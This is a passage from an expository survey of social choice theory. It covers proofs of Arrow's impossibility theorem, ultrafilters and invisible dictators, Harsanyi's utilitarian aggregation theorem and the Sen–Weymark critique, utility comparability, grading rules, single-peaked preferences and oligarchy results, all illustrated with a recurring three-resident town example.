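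The residents still have to check the pairs that include B. If they repeat the procedure, moving C instead of B, they find someone who controls both (A, B) and (B, A). This person must be Omar, because the collective ranking of A and B changed when he moved B, even though Ruth and Lena kept their rankings of the two. That couldn't have happened if Ruth or Lena controlled those pairs. Repeating the procedure with A shows that Omar also controls (B, C) and (C, B), so he is a dictator.

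Majority voting meets every condition here except transitivity. B jumps from bottom to top when Omar moves it. But if Omar ranks the buildings ABC, Ruth BCA and Lena CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a Condorcet cycle.

Philip Reny later showed that a very similar argument proves the main impossibility theorem about strategic voting.

### Decisive groups as an ultrafilter

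Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, studied the whole collection of decisive groups. For any rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, this collection has five properties:

- It contains the whole society.
- It does not contain the empty group.
- If it contains a group, it contains every larger group that includes that group.
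- If it contains two groups, it contains their overlap, the group of people who belong to both.
- For every group, it contains either that group or the rest of society.

Mathematicians call such a collection an ultrafilter. The last property follows from splitting the whole society in two. Proving the property about overlaps requires a new profile. Suppose groups G and H are both decisive.

| People | Ranking |
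|---|---|
| In both G and H | xyz |
| Only in G | zxy |
| Only in H | yzx |
| In neither | zyx |

Suppose G and H are decisive groups, everyone in G prefers x to y, everyone in H prefers y to z, and only the people in both groups prefer x to z, while everyone else prefers z to x. Then xPy and yPz because the groups are decisive, and xPz by transitivity. The social ranking of x and z therefore matches the preference of the overlap against everyone else's, which makes the overlap decisive. If G and H had no members in common, everyone would prefer z to x and xPz would violate weak Pareto, so two decisive groups always share a member.

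Under majority voting among three residents, Ruth and Omar are a decisive group, and so are Omar and Lena. Omar, the only member of both groups, is not decisive on his own. The overlap of two decisive groups can fail to be decisive here because majority voting does not always give a transitive ranking.

In a finite society, the overlap of all the decisive groups is itself decisive. It cannot be empty, and it cannot have two or more members, because splitting it would produce a smaller decisive group. It therefore contains exactly one person, the dictator.

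### Infinite societies and invisible dictators

If a society has infinitely many members, the splitting may never end. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the even numbers might be decisive, then the multiples of four, then the multiples of eight, without any one person being decisive. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that Arrow's conditions can all hold together in an infinite society. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, notes that Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published his proof.

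The result is relevant to economics because economists use infinite populations to model very large economies. One can construct such a rule from an ultrafilter that contains no one-person group. Three alternatives have 13 possible rankings, so every profile divides the people into at most 13 groups, each sharing one ranking. Exactly one of these groups belongs to the ultrafilter, and society adopts that group's ranking.

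This rule satisfies weak Pareto because the chosen group shares any unanimous preference. It satisfies independence because society ranks x above y exactly when the people who prefer x to y form a group in the ultrafilter, which depends only on how people rank x and y. Nobody is a dictator, because if one person disagrees with everyone else, the others form a group in the ultrafilter and society adopts their preference.

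Even without a dictator, power can be extremely concentrated. Suppose the society is a continuum, in which each person has zero weight, and divide it into 100 groups of equal size. One of them must be decisive, so 1% of the population can overrule the other 99%. With a million equal groups, a millionth of the population is enough. Kirman and Sondermann described this as rule by an "invisible dictator". They added idealised members to the society, one for each ultrafilter that does not correspond to an actual person. Each rule without a real dictator then had a dictator among the added members.

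The rule also does not treat people equally. Suppose the even-numbered people are decisive and all prefer x to y, while the odd-numbered people all prefer y to x. If 1 swaps preferences with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, the collective preference reverses, even though the only change is who holds which preference.

A rule of this kind also cannot be written down in any ordinary way. The standard axioms of set theory do not imply that the required ultrafilters exist unless they include the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a method for constructing them. Eastaugh reports a related result by the economist Reiju Mihara about a society in which a computer can determine who belongs to each group. Any rule for this society that meets Arrow's conditions would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop, which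 no program can solve in general. Mihara's later paper, *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives a concrete example of a rule, but computing its results takes an "oracle", an imaginary device that solves problems no program can.

Arrow's own theorem needs none of this machinery. Eastaugh shows that a very weak system of arithmetic is enough to prove it.

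### New proofs since 2024

D'Antoni starts from majority cycles and shows that every non-dictatorial rule has the same problem. He assumes that nobody's ranking has ties. With three people and three alternatives, there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a strict collective ranking to each of the 216 profiles. But if a rule meets weak Pareto and independence and never produces a cycle, it must treat every pair of alternatives in the same way. That leaves only eight candidates:

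- three dictatorships;
- majority voting;
- "minority" voting, which sides with the smaller group unless everyone agrees;
- three rules that always reverse one person's preference unless everyone agrees.

Each of the five non-dictatorial candidates produces a cycle for some profile. For example, the rule that reverses Ruth's preferences produces one when Ruth ranks the buildings CBA, Omar BCA and Lena CAB. The rule puts A above B and B above C because Ruth prefers the opposite, but it also puts C above A because all three prefer C to A.

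The number of candidates grows quickly, to 128 for four people and more than two billion for six, so D'Antoni gives a general method for finding the cycle. It starts with a winning group, meaning one that prevails against everyone else, that contains no smaller winning group. If the group has two or more members, the method splits it in two and uses the three rankings from the splitting argument above. Neither part can win alone, so the rest of society wins when it joins either part, and a cycle results. If the group has only one member, and that person is not a dictator, some group without that person also wins. Suppose Ruth wins alone, and so does a group W without her. If only Ruth prefers x to y, only the members of W prefer y to z, and everyone prefers z to x, the collective ranking cycles.

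Arrow's theorem also covers rankings with ties. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended D'Antoni's method to include them and proved a stronger result. They showed that with ten alternatives, for example, any non-dictatorial rule that meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence must, for some profile, produce a cycle through all ten. There is then no winner, because every alternative loses to some other, whereas a cycle among only three could still leave another alternative that beats all the rest.

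Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol turned the problem into geometry in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2022, published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in March 2026), building on a more advanced proof that Yuliy Baryshnikov published in 1993. They represent each strict ranking of A, B and C as a triangle. The corners of the triangle for ABC are the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "A over C". Two triangles share an edge if their rankings differ only by a swap of neighbours, as ABC and ACB do. The six triangles form a ring with a triangular hole at each end. The corners of one hole are the preferences in the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, and the corners of the other are the preferences in the reverse cycle.

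The profiles of two voters form a larger shape made of 36 triangles. Independence lets a rule map its corners to the corners of the ring one at a time, since each corner concerns a single pair of alternatives. The proof uses the index lemma, which relates the number of times a closed curve winds around a point to a count of the triangles inside it. The proof shows that, unless one of the voters is a dictator, the rule would have to map some profile onto a hole, which is a cycle. A separate argument extends the result to any finite number of voters and any larger number of alternatives.

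This approach also gives a new result on restricted domains. For two voters and three alternatives, Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol worked out which restrictions on the profiles allow a non-dictatorial rule. They also found a counterexample to Baryshnikov's conjecture that these restrictions were connected with contractible spaces, which can shrink continuously to a point. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, use related shapes, including the Klein bottle, but describe their result as a reformulation of Arrow's theorem and not an independent proof.

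Bonifacio's *Dictatorial profiles* (October 2026) gives a shorter proof, again for rankings without ties. He calls a profile dictatorial if the collective ranking is the same as some person's ranking and nobody with a different ranking can change it alone. Suppose the town votes by majority. If Ruth and Omar rank the buildings ABC and Lena ranks them CBA, the profile is dictatorial, because the result is ABC whatever Lena does. If Ruth's ranking is ABC, Omar's ACB and Lena's BAC, the result is still ABC, but the profile is not dictatorial, because Omar could change the result to BAC by switching his ranking to CBA.

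Bonifacio proves that a rule for finitely many people has a dictator exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial. He then shows that weak Pareto and independence force every profile to be dictatorial. Part of the argument explains why the collective ranking must always be one that somebody actually holds. Suppose it is ABC, but nobody's ranking is ABC. Then each person prefers B to A, or C to B, or both. Without changing either of these preferences, everyone can adopt a ranking that puts C above A:

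| Preferences on A–B and B–C | New ranking |
|---|---|
| B over A, B over C | BCA |
| A over B, C over B | CAB |
| B over A, C over B | CBA |

By independence, society still puts A above B and B above C, so by transitivity it puts A above C. But everyone now prefers C to A, which violates weak Pareto.

If somebody does hold the collective ranking but the profile is not dictatorial, Bonifacio finds another profile that has the same collective ranking but in which nobody holds it, and the same contradiction follows. In an infinite society every profile must still be dictatorial, but there need not be a dictator. The ultrafilter rule, for example, always copies somebody's ranking but not always the same person's.

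### Proofs by and with computers

In 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin proved by induction that Arrow's theorem for any finite number of people and alternatives follows from the case of two people and three alternatives. They checked that case by computer. Without ties, two people can form 36 profiles, and a rule assigns one of six rankings to each. This gives 6^36 possible rules, or about 10^28, too many to examine one by one. But independence and weak Pareto leave only four possible rules for ranking each pair of alternatives, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations for the three pairs. Of these, 62 produce a cycle for some profile, and the other two are dictatorships.

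Other researchers have used proof assistants, programs that check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Tobias Nipkow verified Arrow's theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, starting from an early version of Geanakoplos's paper, and Freek Wiedijk verified it in Mizar. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), the Mizar proof was longer, which Nipkow attributed to Isabelle's greater automation. The same work describes how Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss wrote Arrow's conditions as axioms in first-order logic, a standard formal language. In this form, the theorem is that the axioms have no finite model, meaning no rule for a finite number of people and alternatives satisfies them all.

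Past errors in the subject are a good reason for such checks. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) lists three published claims that counterexamples later disproved: Arrow's 1951 theorem for more than three alternatives, a variant with a weaker independence condition, and a supposed extension of the theorem to infinite populations. A proof assistant would have rejected the mistaken assumption that Blau found in Arrow's proof. But it cannot check whether the formal conditions express what their author intended, so people still have to check the definitions.

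Holliday and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to verify the properties of a voting method called Split Cycle, not to verify Arrow's theorem. They found that a draft paper about the method had left out some necessary assumptions, such as that certain sets are not empty. They also found that all but one of their proofs needed only one assumption about voters' preferences, that no voter strictly prefers both x to y and y to x. The proof that Split Cycle meets the Pareto condition also required that no voter's preferences form a cycle.

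## Measuring and comparing welfare: Harsanyi and Sen, 1955 to 1977

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If Ruth slightly prefers the gallery to the bathhouse and Omar strongly prefers the bathhouse, their rankings show that they disagree but not how strongly each feels. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used people's choices under risk, which carry more information than rankings, to derive social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities from little more than a Pareto condition.

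### Utility from choices between lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives, such as a 60% chance of the clinic and a 40% chance of the gallery. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get a cardinal utility from a person's preferences between lotteries. Suppose Omar likes the clinic most, with a utility of 1, and the gallery least, with a utility of 0. If he finds the bathhouse for certain exactly as good as the lottery above, the bathhouse has a utility of 0.6. Ruth likes the gallery most and the bathhouse least, and she finds the clinic exactly as good as a 30% chance of the gallery and a 70% chance of the bathhouse.

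| | Gallery (A) | Bathhouse (B) | Clinic (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The method works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive and meet two more axioms. The first is that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not change which of them the person prefers. The second, continuity, excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them. Such a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so aU + b represents the same preferences as U for any positive a.

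### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that each of n people maximises expected utility over the same lotteries, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is (Pareto indifference). Harsanyi's theorem says that society's utility W is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. For every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

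The proof has three steps.

1. If two lotteries give each person the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. W therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities.
2. Toss a coin to choose between lotteries p and q. Each person's utility for the coin toss lies halfway between their utilities for p and q, and society's does as well. The same holds for any other odds.
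3. A function that preserves averages in this way has a flat graph, like a line or a plane. Its formula is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call Harsanyi's proof faulty, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the fault to an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. Later proofs do not need this assumption. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the Pareto condition still leave society's utility close to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

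Pareto indifference is a stronger condition here than it is without risk. Suppose one coin toss gives Ruth and Omar each a prize on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives a prize only to Ruth on heads and only to Omar on tails. Each has a 50% chance of a prize either way, so each is indifferent between the tosses, and the condition requires society to be indifferent too. But Ruth and Omar always end up equal under the first toss and unequal under the second. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the condition.

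In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned a different premise, that society should maximise expected utility. If a town has one prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it, the equally weighted sum of expected utilities is 1 whether the town gives the prize to Ruth or tosses a coin between her and another resident. Many people would call the coin toss fairer. Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to accept the same probabilities.

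### What the weights can be

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. A society that always reversed Ruth's preferences would satisfy it, with a weight of −1 for her and 0 for everyone else. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, worked out what the stronger conditions add:

- Weak Pareto makes every weight zero or positive, with at least one positive, provided there is some pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way.
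- Strong Pareto together with Pareto indifference makes every weight positive.

The proviso about agreement matters because if Omar is indifferent between all the lotteries, no strict preference is unanimous. Society could then reverse all of Ruth's preferences without violating weak Pareto.

Weak Pareto permits a weight of 1 for Ruth and 0 for everyone else, so Ruth would be a dictator if the town used these weights whatever its residents preferred. Strong Pareto rules out zero weights but allows weights of 1,000 for Ruth and 1 for Omar. The buildings then score 1,000, 0.6 and 301, which puts them in Ruth's order. Omar's preferences could decide the ranking only between lotteries that Ruth finds almost equally good. The formula in Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not guarantee fairness.

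It doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem either, because it concerns a single profile and doesn't determine how the weights should change when preferences do. Even for one profile, the weights may not be unique. If Ruth and Omar had identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 would all produce the same W.

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, was meant to make the weights equal. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes. If the observer maximises expected utility, they will rank social states by average utility. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that equal weights mean nothing until someone fixes the individual utility scales, since doubling a person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the social ranking unchanged. They also doubt that an observer who has given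 up all personal preferences is still a particular person.

A more direct way to get equal weights is to assume anonymity. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, allow the utility numbers to vary and show that anonymity then makes the weights equal. But swapping Ruth's and Omar's numbers tests fairness only if the numbers are on a common scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) finds the same limit in a version of the theorem for infinitely many people, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales have a cardinal meaning.

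### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi took his theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen disputed this in the 1970s, and John Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) made the criticism widely known. Sen and Weymark accept the mathematics but object that the utilities in the sum describe choices between lotteries, and the theorem does not show that these utilities also measure how well people's lives go.

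Suppose well-being has its own scale, and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. People would then be averse to risk, preferring 5 units of well-being for certain to a 50% chance of 10 units and a 50% chance of none.

| Well-being of Ruth and Omar | Total well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between these outcomes, but a society that adds utilities with equal weights prefers the equal one. Such a society therefore meets all of Harsanyi's conditions without being utilitarian. Its ranking is closer to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

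Weymark adds that even summing utilities is a matter of convention. If U is always positive and represents someone's preferences, U³ ranks every lottery the same way, although it is no longer an expected utility. If everyone's preferences are represented by these cubes instead, the social ranking is given by the sum of their cube roots.

Harsanyi replied that if society has to use these utilities to evaluate its policies anyway, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". This does not answer the square-root example, where calling utility "welfare" would only change what the word means.

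Greaves gives a better defence of Harsanyi, arguing that "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory. Similarly, a warehouse worker can say that one box is bigger than another, but "twice as big" could refer to height or volume. On this view, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague quantity precise rather than confusing utility with a quantity that was already precise, and the remaining dispute is about words.

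Her defence fails if people meant some other scale all along, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several candidates. One method counts a state of health as half as good as another if two years in the first are as good as one year in the second. This assumes that well-being adds up over time, and most of the methods on their list make a similar assumption. The most general method avoids this by ranking changes as well as outcomes, for example by comparing Omar's gain from replacing the gallery with the bathhouse to his gain from replacing the bathhouse with the clinic. If people already made such comparisons consistently before decision theory, well-being had a scale that did not depend on risk, and whether that scale matches Harsanyi's is a substantive question.

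Others supply the missing premise directly, using what John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives at least as much expected well-being. Utility then rises in a straight line with well-being, so adding up utilities amounts to adding up well-being. But the hypothesis also implies that a fair double-or-nothing bet on all of one's well-being is just as good as declining the bet, which Broome finds implausible at first sight.

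Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, argue less directly, starting with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and has no view about risk. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. His theorem then implies that a weighted sum of utilities ranks the riskless outcomes exactly as total well-being does. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, the two rankings can match only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their well-being. Any other society that meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being, although the weights may be unequal.

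The result depends heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. If people's utilities are the square roots of their well-being, no weighted sum of those utilities ranks every outcome by total well-being, so the utilitarian cannot satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. The result is a good answer to the charge that his theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it does not show that people's attitudes to risk reveal their well-being.

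### What comparisons make possible

If the clinic in the first table is too expensive, the town must choose between the gallery and the bathhouse. With equal weights, the gallery wins by 1 to 0.6. Doubling all of Omar's utilities makes the bathhouse win by 1.2 to 1, although it changes nobody's preferences, even between lotteries. The town's choice therefore depends on how a unit on Ruth's scale compares with a unit on Omar's, a comparison that Robbins thought no observation could establish.

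In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen found a way to study such assumptions one at a time. His rules, called social welfare functionals, turn a list of utility functions into a collective ranking. Each assumption about what the utility numbers mean implies that certain changes to them make no meaningful difference, and the collective ranking must stay the same under those changes. For example, if utilities are not comparable between people, doubling all of Omar's must leave the ranking unchanged. The town therefore can't rank options by adding up utilities, because the doubling could change which option has the highest total.

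d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, combined these requirements with strong Pareto and independence. Independence now means that the collective ranking of x and y depends only on the utilities that each person assigns to those two. In the table, uᵢ is the utility of person i, and β and βᵢ are positive.

| What the utilities convey | Empty changes | Resulting rule |
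|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Any that preserve each person's order | Dictatorship |
| Each person's order and relative gaps | uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βᵢuᵢ | Dictatorship |
| Gains comparable between people | uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βuᵢ | Utilitarianism, given anonymity |
| Levels comparable between people | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Leximin, given anonymity and two more axioms |

**Cardinal utility without comparisons.** The result in the second row holds even though cardinal utilities contain much more information than rankings. Independence requires the rule to rank each pair using only the utilities of those two alternatives, and comparing one gap in utility with another takes at least three. Changing the unit can turn Omar's utilities of 0 and 0.6 into 0 and 600, or 0 and 0.001, so if the gallery wins at 0.6, it must also win at 600. Ruth then prevails over Omar on this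 pair however much is at stake for him, and the proof by decisive groups works as before. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that giving everyone a common zero but separate units is equivalent to having no comparisons at all.

If everyone's scale has the same unit, so that gains can be compared between people, utilitarianism is the only rule that meets strong Pareto, independence and anonymity. For example, suppose x gives Ruth 4 and Omar 0, while y gives each of them 2. Moving the zero of Ruth's scale must not affect the ranking, so we can subtract 2 from both of her utilities. Now x gives Ruth 2 and Omar 0, and y gives Ruth 0 and Omar 2. The two alternatives differ only in who gets which utility, so anonymity and the other axioms require a tie. The same argument applies whenever two totals are equal, and strong Pareto then ensures that a higher total ranks above a lower one.

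The example also shows that a rule that ignores the zero point of each person's utility scale cannot take into account that Ruth is far better off than Omar under x, so it cannot give any weight to equality of utilities.

**Comparable levels.** Leximin ranks alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. It requires comparisons of who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. If x gives utilities of 9 and 0 while y gives 4 and 4, leximin chooses y. Taking the square root of every utility doesn't change that choice, but the alternative with the higher sum changes from x (9 to 8) to y (4 to 3). Moving one person's zero, by adding a constant to all of that person's utilities, can change leximin's choice but not the sum's. Between the gallery and the bathhouse, the worst-off person has 0 either way, so leximin breaks the tie in favour of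 the gallery by 1 to 0.6. If we add 1 to both of Ruth's utilities, leximin chooses the bathhouse, where the worst-off person now has 0.6 instead of 0. The sum still favours the gallery, by 2 to 1.6.

One of the two extra axioms requires that the ranking not depend on the utility levels of people who are indifferent between all the alternatives. Together with the other axioms, it implies that when two people disagree and one is worse off under both alternatives, either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does. The last axiom excludes the rule that systematically favours the best off, which leaves leximin. Leximin is an extreme rule. It ranks one person at 2 and 999 people at 3 above one person at 1 and 999 people at 100. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe it as a dictatorship of a rank, in which whoever is worst off has the power that a named person has in Arrow's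 theorem.

If both levels and gains are comparable, the town can use either rule, or others that take both into account. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought this was the only natural assumption for anyone who accepts comparisons between people. The axioms do not establish where these comparisons come from, however, and two proposals try to build a common scale from what people report.

### Giving everyone the same range

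Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst alternative at 0 and their best at 1, then adds the results. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic case for it in 1999, and Mongin and Pivato name Edi Karni and Uzi Segal among those who reached similar formulas in other ways. The utilities in the first table already have this form, so the gallery scores 1, the bathhouse 0.6 and the clinic 1.3. Doubling Omar's utilities no longer has any effect, because the rule rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The rule also respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike.

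Relative utilitarianism violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ruth comes to like the clinic so much that she now places the gallery halfway between the clinic and the bathhouse. Her utilities become 0.5 for the gallery, 0 for the bathhouse and 1 for the clinic. The bathhouse now beats the gallery by 0.6 to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. The Borda count violates independence for a similar reason. It also gives every voter the same range, but divides it into equal steps, while relative utilitarianism uses choices between lotteries to measure the steps.

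Giving everyone the same range is also an ethical assumption. If Ruth barely cares which building the town gets and Omar's health depends on the clinic, the rule still gives each of them a range of 1. With only two alternatives, the rule reduces to majority voting and discards all information about how much anyone cares.

### Giving everyone the same grades

A town could ask its residents to grade each building in shared words, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, instead of adjusting the numbers afterwards. Median grading then ranks the buildings by their middle grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades, when there are an odd number of people, at least three. Independence holds because each building's median depends only on its own grades.

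| | Ruth | Lena | Omar | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery | excellent | acceptable | terrible | acceptable |
| Bathhouse | good | poor | good | good |

The bathhouse wins, even though Ruth and Lena both prefer the gallery. Median grading can also produce a tie when one resident prefers the gallery and nobody prefers the bathhouse, so it violates strong Pareto. Majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki introduced in 2007, breaks such ties by removing one median grade from each alternative and comparing those that remain.

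Grades make levels comparable, but the rule does not have to be leximin because indifferent people can affect the outcome. Suppose Ruth calls the gallery excellent and the bathhouse acceptable, while Omar calls the gallery terrible and the bathhouse poor. Lena thinks the two are equally good. The gallery wins if she calls both excellent, but the bathhouse wins if she calls both terrible.

The result depends on people meaning the same thing by the same grade. If Omar graded more harshly, he might call the bathhouse in the table above poor and the gallery still terrible. He would still prefer the bathhouse, but its median grade would fall to poor and the gallery would win. Balinski and Laraki therefore insist on a "common language" of grades, though they don't define exactly what makes a language common. In 2016 Michael Morreau showed that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ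 widely enough, grades convey no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

Arrow came to take the idea seriously. In a 2012 interview, he observed that his theorem does not cover voters who call candidates good or bad instead of just ranking them, and said that this "changes the nature of voting".

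## What survives when Arrow's conditions are weakened

Grades and comparable utilities avoid Arrow's impossibility by giving the rule more information. A town that has only rankings must relax one of the conditions instead. Theorists have tried relaxing each condition except non-dictatorship.

### Single-peaked preferences

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black described a common kind of disagreement under which majority voting never cycles. Suppose the town has chosen the clinic and must now set its budget. Ruth's favourite budget is $1 million, Omar's is $2 million and Lena's is $4 million. Each likes a budget less the further it rises above their favourite or falls below it. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

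Omar's favourite beats every other budget. Ruth and Omar vote for it against anything higher, and Omar and Lena vote for it against anything lower. By the same argument, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner for any odd number of voters.

Black also showed that the whole majority ranking is transitive. Given a low, a middle and a high budget, anyone who prefers low to middle has a peak below the middle, and so also prefers low to high. If a majority prefers low to middle, a majority therefore prefers low to high, so there can be no cycle in which low beats middle, middle beats high and high beats low. The same argument, starting with voters who prefer high to middle, rules out the reverse cycle. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, provided that preferences vary enough that nobody is always the median voter.

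The number of voters has to be odd. If Lena leaves, Ruth might rank the budgets 1, 2, 4 and Omar 2, 4, 1. Budget 4 ties with 1, and 1 ties with 2, but both residents prefer 2 to 4, so the ties are not transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's 1980 remedy of adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ballot. If the phantom ranks the budgets 2, 1, 4, that becomes the majority ranking. Unanimous preferences still prevail as long as real voters outnumber phantoms.

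Not every restriction on preferences helps. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena are dividing $100, and each cares only about their own share.

| Division | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $60 | $40 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Z | $40 | $0 | $60 |

Majorities prefer division Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. These preferences are not single-peaked in any order, because the middle division would have to be nobody's worst, and each of the three is somebody's worst. Black's result is therefore better suited to questions of amount or degree than to questions about who gets what. Discussion may sometimes help, since Christian List and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked along a shared scale.

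### Intransitive ties and oligarchy

A collective ordering requires both strict preference and indifference to be transitive. Arrow defended this requirement by arguing that the outcome should not depend on the path a society takes to it, but in 1973 Charles Plott showed that transitive strict preference is enough to guarantee this path independence. In 1969, Sen had already found that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. His rule ranks x above y only when everyone does, and otherwise treats them as tied.

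This rule follows the Pareto criterion wherever it ranks two options and treats all other pairs as ties. If Ruth and Omar are dividing $100, 50–50 ranks above 40–40 because both prefer it. But both divisions tie with 100–0, since Ruth prefers 100–0 and Omar prefers the other two.

Sen did not expect anyone to find the rule attractive, but the alternatives are no better. Allan Gibbard proved in the same year that every rule that meets the relaxed conditions has an oligarchy, which is a fixed group of people. If all its members strictly prefer x to y, society ranks x above y, and if even one member does, society never ranks y above x. The oligarchy has one member in a dictatorship and includes everyone under Sen's rule.

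Two steps of the proof by decisive groups still hold because they use only transitive strict preference: a group that prevails on one pair is decisive on every pair, and the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive. But we can no longer show that when a decisive group is split in two, one part must be decisive, because that step also requires ties to be transitive. In a finite society, the overlap of all the decisive groups is therefore decisive but may have many members, the oligarchs.

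To see that each oligarch has a veto, assume that nobody's ranking has ties. Suppose Ruth is an oligarch who prefers x to y, yet society ranks y above x. Then the people who prefer y to x have prevailed without her, so they form a decisive group that excludes her. That is impossible, because every oligarch belongs to every decisive group.

If the town's rule must also treat residents equally, every resident must be an oligarch. In a town of a million, a single objector can then turn the preference of the other 999,999 into a tie.

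Oligarchies also appear when groups vote on claims instead of alternatives. Suppose a court votes separately on whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both a contract and a breach. *Classification aggregation* (2026) explains that the only rules that respect unanimity and always give consistent verdicts are those that accept a claim exactly when every member of some fixed group accepts it.

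### Forbidding only cycles

A still weaker requirement is that strict collective preference never forms a cycle. This guarantees that every finite set of feasible alternatives contains at least one that no other beats.

Requiring a large majority can prevent cycles without giving anyone a veto. Suppose 100 residents are ranking three buildings, and one building ranks above another only if at least 67 residents prefer it. Each resident must reject at least one of the three preferences in any collective cycle, because no resident's own ranking cycles. But at most 33 residents reject each preference, which accounts for at most 99 people, so no cycle can occur. By the same reasoning, the required majority rises with the number of alternatives, from more than two-thirds for three to more than nine-tenths for ten.

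Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that vetoes return if the rule must also be positively responsive. Under a positively responsive rule, if society ranks x at least as high as y and someone then changes their ranking in favour of x over y, society must rank x strictly above y, so one changed vote is enough to break a tie. With at least four people and three alternatives, any cycle-free rule that meets this condition along with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence gives somebody a veto over every pair. The 67-vote rule avoids this result because it is not positively responsive. Under it, a vote of 50 to 50 is a tie, and so is a vote of 51 to 49.

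Douglas Blair and Robert Pollak (1982) dropped positive responsiveness and considered societies with more alternatives than people. Someone then has a veto over many pairs of alternatives, though not necessarily all of them. To see why in the simplest case, suppose the rule treats all alternatives alike, the town adds a dance hall (D) to its list, and a fourth resident, Ivo, joins the vote.

| Resident | Ranking |
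|---|---|
| Ruth | ABCD |
| Omar | BCDA |
| Lena | CDAB |
| Ivo | DABC |

Three of the town's four residents prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D and three prefer D to A. If any three residents can always outvote the fourth, the town's preferences form a cycle. To avoid this, the town must let at least one resident block the other three.

### Dropping the Pareto condition

Robert Wilson's 1972 theorem covers rules that may override a unanimous preference. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2009) states it in two parts, both of which assume finitely many people and at least three alternatives.

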